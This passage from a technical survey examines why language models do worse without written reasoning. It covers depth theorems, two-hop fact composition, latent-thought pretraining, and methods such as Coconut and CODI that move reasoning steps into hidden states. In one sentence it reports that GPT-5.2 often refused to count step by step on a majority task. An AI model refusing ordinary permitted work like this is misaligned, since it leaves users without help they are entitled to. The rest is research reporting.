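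Some tasks that are hard for a single pass need far fewer tokens. In *pointer chasing*, each entry in a list gives the position of another, and the model has to follow $k$ of these links. That takes about $k$ tokens even if the list is very long.

The same team tested GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model whose interface lets users turn reasoning off, on inputs of size 5 to 101, with 500 examples per size. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to chance on all three tasks. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in line with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and number-matching problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On tasks that are easy in the BAPO model, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect without reasoning and didn't use more tokens as the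 lists grew.

A model might write more for longer inputs even when it doesn't need to, so the team also limited the length of GPT-5.2's visible reasoning. On number matching and graph paths, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while a limit of 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at the largest input size. This supports the claim that the model needs some minimum amount of written reasoning, although it wrote much more than that by default. The majority task was less informative because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or immediately gave a wrong total.

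### Latent steps that grow with the input

These limits apply to a fixed number of passes, and overcoming them doesn't require written steps. Theorems by He and colleagues also cover latent steps. A fixed number of latent steps is still a shallow circuit, but the limits no longer apply if the number grows with the input. A vector can hold more than a token, so a task may need fewer latent steps than written ones, but a serial task still needs more of them as the input grows.

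Looped models are one way to add depth, because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a looped model can simulate $T$ written steps with $T$ loops. They also trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers with no written steps. A one-layer model got 0.0% right, the same layer applied 12 times got 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model got 100%. On generated arithmetic problems with several dependent quantities, a single layer used once got 24.5%, while one layer looped eight times matched an eight-layer model at 73.2%. Looping added no parameters, so the improvement came from the extra depth.

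Xu and Sato compare latent and written steps by representing a computation as a graph, with one node for each intermediate result. A written chain works through the nodes one at a time, so it can finish in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. A latent step can compute all the nodes at the same level together, so the number of latent steps only has to match the graph's depth. The example with eight permutations takes roughly seven written steps or three latent ones.

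They state this precisely for small numbers of steps. Let $\mathrm{TC}^k$ be the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with majority gates, polynomial size and depth about $\log^k n$. With about $\log^k n$ latent steps, models can solve exactly the problems in $\mathrm{TC}^k$. With a written chain of the same length, they can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^{k-1}$, which theorists believe is a smaller class.

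The advantage depends on vectors that get wider as the input grows, because they have to hold many results at once, but real models have a fixed width. Xu and Sato also count one loop as equal to one written token, although a loop recomputes every position. They justify this by arguing that the two take a similar amount of time on modern hardware.

In the experiments, looped models did need fewer iterations. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the chains' results taken from the better of two training methods.

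| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Path between two nodes | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The longest chains still scored higher than eight loops on graph paths and edit distance, so the looped models' advantage here is using fewer steps rather than reaching the best accuracy.

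Written chains have their own advantage on tasks where randomness helps. For example, a program can estimate how many assignments satisfy a logical formula by trying many at random. A model that writes its steps samples each token, so it can run a randomised method like this. The latent steps in Xu and Sato's analysis are deterministic. Xu and Sato prove that written chains can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems that latent steps can't, assuming that some of these problems have efficient randomised solutions but no efficient deterministic ones. When they trained models to sample random colourings of a graph, the model with a written chain spread its samples more evenly than the looped model, which favoured a smaller set. Because the proof assumes deterministic latent steps, it wouldn't cover a model that added random numbers to its hidden states.

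### How much of the measured loss this explains

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but most questions people ask a model are short. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can simulate finite-state machines and decide graph connectivity if their depth grows only like $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. Doubling the input length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers. Small models trained on finite-state tasks also needed a depth close to what the theory predicts. A large model may therefore have enough layers for many problems that it currently can't solve without a chain of thought.

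Tests that He and colleagues ran on larger models support the same conclusion. They described the $A_5$ task in words, as rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On products of four elements, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its chain and 1% when filler replaced the chain. A two-layer model trained for the task can handle about eight elements in one pass, so lack of depth is an unlikely explanation, although the large models also had to look up each rotation in a table in the prompt, which takes some extra layers. The Qwen3 models did just as badly without a chain on addition modulo 60 in the same format, where the ceiling is 1. The researchers had expected almost no loss from removing the chain there, as on the counting task.

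This matters for the losses on MATH-500 and AIME because nobody knows the ceiling of either benchmark. The theorem guarantees only that accuracy without a chain is no higher than the ceiling, and the addition test shows that it can be far lower. Many of the problems that the models missed may therefore need no serial work.

Training also made a large difference on tasks that one pass can do. One group in the small-model experiments has 60 elements and a ceiling of 1, but models answering in a single pass got only a quarter of its 128-element products right. They had learned a shortcut that narrows the answer to four candidates but did not learn the rest of the method. When training supplied only the final answer, models did no better than guessing even at adding eight numbers modulo 60. Models of the same design learned that task when training supplied the running total at every position.

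## The view that training text leaves out the steps

Answering "In what year was Marcus's friend born?" takes two lookups, one to find the friend and one to find the friend's birth year. Researchers call this a *two-hop question* and the unnamed friend the *bridge*. Models often fail such questions when they must answer immediately, even if they can answer each half separately. These failures are surprising because two lookups in sequence should fit easily into a model with dozens of layers.

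Models may be less accurate without written steps because ordinary text gives them little practice at combining facts unaided, and seldom records what its author worked out between one sentence and the next. Lack of depth is a poor explanation for the drop. If the training text is the cause, better text might raise accuracy when models answer without written steps, with no change to their design.

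### Two facts about invented people

The makers of commercial models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell whether a model combined two facts or had read the answer somewhere. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, plus one friend and one enemy. The team split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. They trained small models from scratch on five paraphrased biographies of each person. Most of the models used the GPT-2 Small design, which is old and has 124 million parameters.

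These models learned the single facts but couldn't combine them. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions about the first group, a model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions and 1% of two-hop questions about the second group. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the first group and left it at 1% for the second. Models with 354 million and 774 million parameters also got 1% of two-hop questions about the second group right.

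The team then added combined facts about only the first group to the pretraining text. It tried nine mixtures. Some of the added text was in English and some was in triples, a compact database notation that lists a person, a relation and a value. Some of it named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and some left the name out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Combined facts generally made up 70% of the training text.

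After pretraining, the team fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group. It tested the models on the remaining quarter (the exposed people below) and on the second group (the unexposed people). The table gives two-hop accuracy in percent.

| Text added in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1 | 1 |
| English, bridge named | 2 | 2 |
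| English, bridge omitted | 54 | 1 |
| English, both versions | 68 | 1 |
| Triples, bridge named | 2 | 2 |
| Triples, bridge omitted | 71 | 1 |
| Triples, both versions | 69 | 1 |
| English and triples, both versions | 76 | 1 |
| All of the above formats | 71 | 1 |

No mixture improved accuracy on questions about unexposed people. Accuracy was zero even when the model got both halves of the question right, so forgotten facts don't explain the failure. A model of the same size with a more modern, Llama-style design showed the same pattern, with accuracy of at most 78% on exposed people and 2% on unexposed people. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% throughout, so practice with two hops didn't extend to three.

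Sentences that name the bridge spell out the intermediate step, much as a chain of thought does, but a model trained on them alone still couldn't answer without writing out that step. Karmim and colleagues think this is because sentences that omit the bridge are more like the test.

The gains on exposed people may come from memorizing answers rather than combining facts. The added sentences state two-hop facts about the same people that the test asks about, and the test questions are new only in that fine-tuning left them out. A model could learn "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" as a single fact and repeat it later without working out that the friend is Delia Crane. In support of this explanation, the model trained on the best mixture correctly answered 76% of all two-hop questions about exposed people, but only 60% of those where it got both halves right. If it were combining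 the halves, it should do better when it has both.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people from the added text, rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that small models don't learn to combine facts from ordinary biographies, but weaker evidence that they learn to do so from the added text.

### Why the second lookup fails

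Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small model to find where the process breaks down. They used made-up symbols in place of people. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 facts that linked it to other entities. They trained the eight-layer model on all 40,000 facts and on two-hop examples built from 95% of them. Here, "practised" facts are those used in the two-hop examples, and "isolated" facts are the other 5%, which appeared only as single facts.

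| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 99–100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97–99% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 74–97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 54–84% |

The standard model could therefore answer questions when the first fact was isolated, but never when the second was. The proposed explanation is that the two lookups happen in different layers. When the model learns that Delia Crane was born in Ashford, her name is in the input, so the lower layers find "Ashford" and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question about Marcus, the lower layers first have to find Delia. By the time she is represented in the hidden state, only the upper layers are left to look up her birth city, and they have never learned to do so. Two-hop examples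 teach the upper layers this lookup, but only for the facts in those examples.

Several experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues decoded each layer's hidden states into token probabilities and found that the bridge was strongly present by layer 5, and that the probability of the final answer rose after that. They also replaced the bridge's hidden state with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. During training, the model answered correctly more often after this swap, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. The first lookup therefore seems to work, and to produce a similar hidden state however the model arrives at the bridge.

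The best evidence comes from an attempt to fix the model. The team trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. This training contained no two-hop examples, yet it substantially raised accuracy on the two tests the model had been failing.

A looped design makes that extra training unnecessary. The basic version runs four layers twice, so a fact it learns for the first run is also available in the second. The total depth is still eight layers. The improvement comes from using the same stored facts twice, whereas the looped models in the previous section improved because of added depth. The ranges in the table cover two model designs, each trained on the symbols and on natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database.

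These looped models combined facts that they had never seen combined, so Karmim and colleagues' claim that exposure is necessary seems too strong. But an entity with one isolated fact also had about 19 practised ones, so the models had usually seen it as a bridge before. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose bridge appears in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer, a looped one and a third design called DiscoLoop answered almost none of them. The stricter test probably explains most of the conflict, although the two teams' training methods also differed.

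Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a family of looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input. This comes close to writing the bridge down and reading it back. Two of the three variants answered the questions almost perfectly when training scored only the answers.

Pretraining, however, scores a model on every token, and when Baton was trained this way, its accuracy rose and then fell. After the fall, the model could still recall both facts but could no longer perform the second lookup. Removing the part of the gradient that depends on the particular training set raised the peak accuracy but did not prevent the decline. Most controlled studies of two-hop questions score only the answer, so a design that succeeds in one of them may fail in real pretraining.

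Larger models may also recall facts in a less orderly way than this account implies. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes models as recalling facts across tokens as well as across layers, with each kind of recall making the other easier. Its experiments leave unclear how recall across tokens affects the final answer, though the effect seems larger for weaker models and for questions with more hops.

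### Following a link stated in the prompt

In all of these experiments, the model had to recall facts from its weights, but a model can also fail when the prompt contains every fact it needs. Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with a deliberately easy task. Three sentences give three people's birth years, and three more each introduce another person born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of one of the second three people. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

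The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on at least a trillion tokens of filtered web text. All of them correctly answered at least 99% of one-step questions, where the prompt states the person's birth year directly. On the two-step version, every model except the 8B transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. The 8B transformers scored about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Different wordings and kinds of facts gave similar results.

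The explanation from the previous experiments doesn't easily apply here. The birth years are in the text, where any layer can attend to them, so the upper layers don't have to store anything. The models seem not to have learned to follow a link, apparently because web text rarely requires it. Allen-Zhu's earlier work is consistent with this reading. A slightly modified transformer with under 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic version of the task when its pretraining included examples of multi-hop retrieval throughout.

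Commercial models have since learned to follow links in a prompt. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for every step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, and required an immediate answer. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 is much larger than Allen-Zhu's models and had also been through later stages of training, so the result doesn't show whether size or the later training produced the skill.

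### Recall in commercial models

Commercial models can also combine facts from memory to some extent, which is the main evidence against the view that ordinary training never teaches this. An earlier study, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, with mixed results. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Real facts appear in many different contexts in pretraining, while the invented facts appeared only in the fine-tuning examples.

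Greenblatt, who also ran the tests on competition problems described earlier, used only real facts. A typical question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Hardly anyone would have written down the answer, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent when the model had to answer at once and when it counted from 1 to 300 first.

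| Model | Two hops | Two hops, counting | Three hops | Three hops, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, a much older model, reached 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so progress wasn't steady.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface reporting it, which would have raised them.

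Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates recalling several facts from using one fact to find another. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 86% of the time. When asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 89% to 36%. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Zhang and colleagues' small model failed at the same kind of lookup.

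These results rule out the strongest version of the exposure argument, that a model can answer only combinations it has read. They don't conflict with the failures on unexposed people, because elements, presidents and Nobel laureates appear in many sentences that link one fact to another. If exposure matters, better-known facts should be easier to combine, but the evidence is mixed. On a set of facts that Greenblatt judged more prominent, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

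### Writing the author's thoughts into the text

Training text can leave out steps in a calculation as well as links between facts. A textbook might state the pen problem from the first section and follow it with "so each person gets 7", without mentioning 36 or 28. A model trained on this text has to predict the 7 without the steps that lead to it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) have a model write the missing thoughts, then train on the expanded text.

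They call these thoughts *latent* in the statistical sense, meaning that nobody observes them. The thoughts consist of ordinary words, unlike the latent steps described earlier. If $X$ is a piece of text and $Z$ is the thought behind it, the model learns the probability of both together:

$$p(Z,X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z).$$

It also learns $q(Z \mid X)$, the probability of a thought given the text. The model can learn both with ordinary next-token training. The team cuts each document into pieces of about eight sentences and has GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write a thought for each piece. They place the thought before or after the text with equal probability. The model learns to think and then write when the thought comes first, and to work out what an author must have been thinking when it comes second. Special markers separate thoughts from text.

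Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical web pages. Every run used 8 billion tokens in total, and all but one limited the original text to 480 million. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New text throughout, with no repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
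| Original text, rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with separate thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Thoughts helped more than much more real text did. Part of the benefit may come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, but GPT-4o-mini also produced the rewritten text in the third row, which helped less.

For all of these scores, the model wrote a chain before answering. When the team had the same model write its chain as ordinary text, without the thought markers, accuracy fell to 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K, barely better than training on rewritten text. Most of the advantage over rewriting is therefore a gain in explicit reasoning, and it depends on the model writing thoughts at test time in the format it practised.

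### A model that writes its own thoughts

A stronger model won't always be available to supply the thoughts, so Ruan and colleagues also had TinyLlama produce its own. They began with a small set of thoughts from GPT-4o-mini and then repeated a loop they call BoLT, short for bootstrapping latent thoughts. In each round, the current model writes several candidate thoughts for a piece of text, four by default. Each candidate gets a weight,

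$$w = \frac{p(Z,X)}{q(Z \mid X)},$$

and the procedure picks one at random, with a higher chance for a higher weight. The next model trains on the text together with the chosen thoughts.

The numerator is large when a thought is plausible in itself and makes the text easier to predict. The denominator lowers the weight of thoughts that the model produces often. If thought A has twice the numerator of thought B, but the model is four times as likely to write it, A gets half of B's weight. Without a selection step like this, it would be unclear why training a model on its own output should improve it. More candidates per round led to better models, at least up to eight.

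MATH accuracy rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the team fine-tuned each model on MATH problems before the test. The models also did better than models trained with the same amount of computation on the original text alone. GSM8K accuracy fell from round to round but stayed above those baselines, and the drop disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding everyday word problems.

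The models also got better from round to round at predicting unseen mathematical text without writing any thoughts first. Some of the benefit may therefore extend to implicit reasoning within a single forward pass. But a small improvement in predicting text doesn't show that the models can solve problems without written steps, and the team doesn't report how accurately they do so.

### Thoughts behind legal opinions

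The same idea works outside mathematics. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B to write a train of thought, including hesitations and checks, for each of 150,000 scientific and mathematical passages and 150,000 passages from American legal opinions. They then trained the base version of the same model on the passages, either alone or with the train of thought before each one.

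The base model scored 65.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Training on scientific passages alone raised this to 67.3%, and training on passages with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. Training on legal passages gave 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. Adding thoughts to the legal passages even raised accuracy on science and mathematics questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%.

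Most of the gain came from hard questions. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, as rated by GPT-4o, accuracy was 41.3% for the base model, 43.9% after training on plain scientific text and 51.8% after training on scientific text with thoughts. On the easiest questions, all three were within about a point of each other. The models trained on thoughts wrote longer thoughts for harder questions.

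One would expect this pattern if the models were learning to use written steps better. The prompts contained worked examples with thoughts inside the same tags as in training, so the models trained on thoughts were also more used to the format. As with TinyLlama, no test required the models to answer immediately.

Other methods use reinforcement learning to train models to produce thoughts. Ishibashi and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues both discuss Quiet-STaR (2024), which trains a model to produce useful thinking tokens on ordinary text, without problems or an answer key. No other model has to write examples. Karmim and colleagues mention RLP (2026), a newer method that makes reinforcement learning part of pretraining, as a possible remedy for the two-hop failures, but they didn't test it.

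### Early reasoning data or a later stage

Developers usually save most of their reasoning data for mid-training and the stages after it. Allen-Zhu argues that this is too late and recommends mixing simple multi-step examples into pretraining well before the first trillion tokens, so that the model's hidden states adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge.

The argument relies on two earlier studies in the same series. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions couldn't learn to correct mistakes through a short round of fine-tuning. It needed about as much further training as the original pretraining. In the other, models that could recall facts reliably still couldn't compare or classify them unless they wrote the facts down first. Both studies are evidence against leaving a skill to a brief final stage, but they don't show that early pretraining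 is better than a long mid-training stage. None of the 64 models in Allen-Zhu's newer study trained on the recommended mixture.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, compared the two schedules directly, although with a small, 124-million-parameter model. Their training data consisted of 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles. The staged runs used the general text, then the solutions, then reinforcement learning. The mixed runs added the solutions to the last part of pretraining and continued training on some of them during reinforcement learning.

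Mixing is simple in their setup because reinforcement learning becomes another source of training text. The model attempts each puzzle several times and trains only on the correct attempts. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4, so a hard puzzle counts about as much as an easy one.

After mid-training but before reinforcement learning, the best staged model was more accurate on the main puzzles than any mixed model. After reinforcement learning, the best mixed models were more accurate, including on puzzles larger than any they had trained on. The mixed models also kept more of their general ability, measured before reinforcement learning. But staged training was more accurate at intermediate amounts of computation, and mixed training at the smallest and largest.

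The comparison may overstate the advantage of mixing somewhat, because it takes the best result from each side and the team tried more mixed configurations than staged ones. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues added a little mid-training data to reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a model with 760 million parameters. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same or fell very slightly, but the model forgot less. The team added the reasoning data late in both experiments, so neither tests Allen-Zhu's advice to start early. Both also concern explicit reasoning, since the puzzle data consists of worked solutions.

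The closest evidence on timing for implicit reasoning comes from the experiment with invented people. When Karmim and colleagues left two-hop questions until fine-tuning and updated all of the model's weights, accuracy on two-hop questions about the first group reached 99%, but accuracy on single facts about the second group, half of the population, fell to 1%. When pretraining included combined facts, the best mixture gave 76% on two-hop questions and kept 82% of the single facts about the second group. This favours earlier exposure, but the fine-tuning data included no biographies. Mixing helped Song's models retain much more, so a later stage that included some of the original biographies might have done nearly as well.

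## The view that trained models can move their steps into hidden states

A model that writes good chains can supply the steps that ordinary text leaves out. Several teams have used written chains to train models that reach the answer with fewer written steps, or none. According to *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), written steps teach a model how to solve a task during training and hold its intermediate results at test time. The idea is that if hidden states could hold those results instead, the model would need written steps only during training.

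The main tests of this idea use grade-school arithmetic. The training data is usually a set of about 385,000 problems, most of which GPT-4 generated in the style of GSM8K. Most experiments cut each chain down to its equations. For the pen problem, that leaves

$$3\times12=36,\qquad 36-8=28,\qquad 28\div4=7.$$

These chains are about 20 to 25 tokens long, and 99% of them have at most six steps. That makes them far easier to move into hidden states than the chains of several thousand tokens that current models write for competition problems.

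### Copying a chain into the layers

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses three models. A *teacher* writes out the chain of thought. A *student* learns to answer directly, using some of the teacher's hidden states. Since the teacher's states aren't available at test time, an *emulator* learns to predict them from the question alone.

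The teacher's hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the chain. The method takes one vector from each layer and moves along the chain as it goes up. In the pen problem, the vectors for the lower layers would come from around "3×12" and those for the upper layers from around "28". The emulator therefore has to get through the whole chain on its way up the layers, in a single pass. Its training minimizes the squared distance between the teacher's vectors $z_l$ and its own predictions $\hat z_l$, added up over the $L$ layers:

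$$\min \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert z_l - \hat z_l \rVert^2.$$

This objective causes trouble when a problem has more than one good chain. The pen problem could just as well begin with 12×3, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is then an average of the two chains' states, which may match neither chain. For word problems, the emulator therefore also predicts which token the teacher is writing, using a different vector for each possible token. Finally, the researchers join the emulator to the student and train the pair on answers alone, so the pair's internal steps can come to differ from the teacher's.

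With GPT-2 Medium, the method got 96% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 2% for a model trained only on answers. On GSM8K it scored 22%, while the same model scored 44% with a written chain. The finished system produces only the answer and can't reason in writing. The teacher, which still writes chains, is a separate model.

### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber replaced all this with a simpler procedure, which they call *stepwise internalization*. Training starts with complete chains and then removes tokens from the beginning of each chain, eight more per epoch (one pass through the training data). If the chain $z$ has $m$ tokens and the schedule has removed $s(t)$ of them by training step $t$, the loss is

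$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\; z_{1+\min(s(t),\,m)\,:\,m} \mid x\big).$$

The model learns to produce the remaining steps of the chain, and then the answer $y$, directly after the question $x$. Once "3×12=" is removed from the pen problem, the model has to begin with 36, so it must do the multiplication internally. Once "36−8=" is removed too, it has to begin with 28, and eventually with 7.

The procedure is fragile. Each deletion changes the loss suddenly and makes the optimizer's running estimates outdated, so the researchers reset the optimizer. They also remove one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, which gives the model some practice at the next stage. Without either precaution, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero during training and never recovered. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed, and removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing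 them from the beginning. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, only one learned the task.

In one successful case, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, was trained to move its steps into hidden states and then got 99% of nine-digit multiplications right without writing any steps. The written chain for such a problem has 246 tokens, and a model trained only on answers got none of the problems right. The result is consistent with the theorems about depth, because shallow circuits can do multiplication. It also shows that a model with enough layers for a task can still fail completely at it without the right training.

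The gains on GSM8K were less even. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Written chain | Steps deleted | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

Phi-3 gained almost nothing, and it was the model with the most to lose from giving up its chain.

Once training has removed the last written steps, the model goes straight to the answer, and the final stage of training does nothing to maintain its ability to write steps. If training stops early, the model still writes the later part of each chain. On eleven-digit multiplication, which GPT-2 Small couldn't fully internalize, a partly converted model still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as a model writing the full chain. Deng and colleagues leave to future work a model that can reason either in writing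 or in hidden states.

### Feeding the last hidden state back in

Deleting written steps also removes the extra passes that came with them, so the model has to do all its reasoning in the layers of one pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that keeps some of those passes. It trains a model to take latent steps, with special tokens marking where they begin and end.

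Training again moves through stages. At stage $k$, the first $k$ written steps give way to $kc$ latent steps, where $c$ is the number of latents per written step. If $s_1,\dots,s_S$ are the written steps and $a$ is the answer, the loss at that stage is

$$-\log P_\theta\big(s_{k+1},\dots,s_S,\,a \mid x,\, z_1,\dots,z_{kc}\big).$$

With $c=2$, two latents first replace "3×12=36", and the model learns to continue with "36−8=28". The loss has no term for the latents themselves, so they don't have to encode 36 or anything else in particular, as long as they make the remaining text easier to predict.

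The table shows GPT-2's accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that require finding a path through linked statements about invented categories.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages, with blank tokens instead of latents | 24.1 | 96.6 |
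| Stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

The fourth row is good evidence for starting from written chains. A model with six latent steps, trained only on final answers, did no better than a model with no latents. On GSM8K, the latents themselves also helped, since a model given the same training with blank tokens instead scored 10 points lower. On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain came from the staged training, which casts some doubt on Hao and colleagues' suggestion that the latents search several paths at once.

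Coconut can still write out its reasoning, at least on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues took one trained model and ended its latent phase after zero to six latents. The model then wrote out the remaining steps, or the whole path if it had used no latents. Its answers became more accurate as it used more latents, so writing was no longer the better way for it to reason. This comparison used a synthetic puzzle and a small model, and they don't report a similar one for GSM8K.

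### One set of weights for both kinds of reasoning

Coconut stops training on full written chains after its first stage. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspect that the stages themselves are the weakness, because a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. CODI has no stages. One set of weights practises both kinds of reasoning throughout, and the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

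$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}}$ is the ordinary loss for writing the chain and the answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$ is the loss for giving the answer after six latent steps, which the model produces one after another as in Coconut. The last term links the two runs:

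$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,h^{l}_{\text{written}} - h^{l}_{\text{latent}}\,\big|.$$

The matching loss compares the hidden states of the written and latent runs in all $M$ layers at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". By then, the written run has processed its chain and is about to produce the answer, so its hidden states should contain what the chain contributed. The loss adjusts only the latent run and treats the written run's hidden states as a fixed target.

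CODI's training data leaves out the last step of the written chain, which in the pen problem is "28÷4=7". If that step stayed in, the written run could copy the 7 from the text, and its hidden state at the colon would reflect a copied number instead of the reasoning. When Shen and colleagues kept the last step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 43.7% to 31.7%.

The full CODI method nearly matched the written chain's 44.1% on GPT-2. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for the written chain and 30.9% for training on answers only. Gradual deletion scored 19.0% on the same Llama model, which was worse than training without the chains. CODI also worked with chains in full sentences, scoring 35.3% on GPT-2 compared with 34.8% for the written chain, and ran 5.9 times as fast.

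In the ablations, learning to write chains made the model much better at hidden reasoning, provided that training linked the two. Without the matching loss, latent accuracy fell to 24.5%, although the model still wrote chains well. It had learned two separate skills, and practice at one barely helped the other. A version that took its target states from a separate, finished teacher and gave the student no practice at writing scored 27.1%. Teaching the student to write chains as well raised its latent accuracy to 42.2%, so the two modes didn't compete in this setup.

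Of these methods, CODI is the most likely to have produced a model that can reason both in writing and in hidden states, because it trains on full written chains until the end. But Shen and colleagues don't report the final model's accuracy when it writes out its steps. Their written-chain scores come from models trained only to write, so we don't know whether sharing weights between the two kinds of reasoning lowered CODI's written accuracy.

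### Latents that grow alike

If latent steps work like written ones, more of them should help with harder problems. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Coconut. Accuracy improved from one latent step to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%.

The latents in the failed model had become nearly identical. The average distance between them was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run with the same number of latents. When the researchers converted the latents into their most likely tokens, they found mostly numbers and almost no arithmetic operators. For the pen problem, the latents in such a model might encode 36 and 8 but not whether to subtract or divide.

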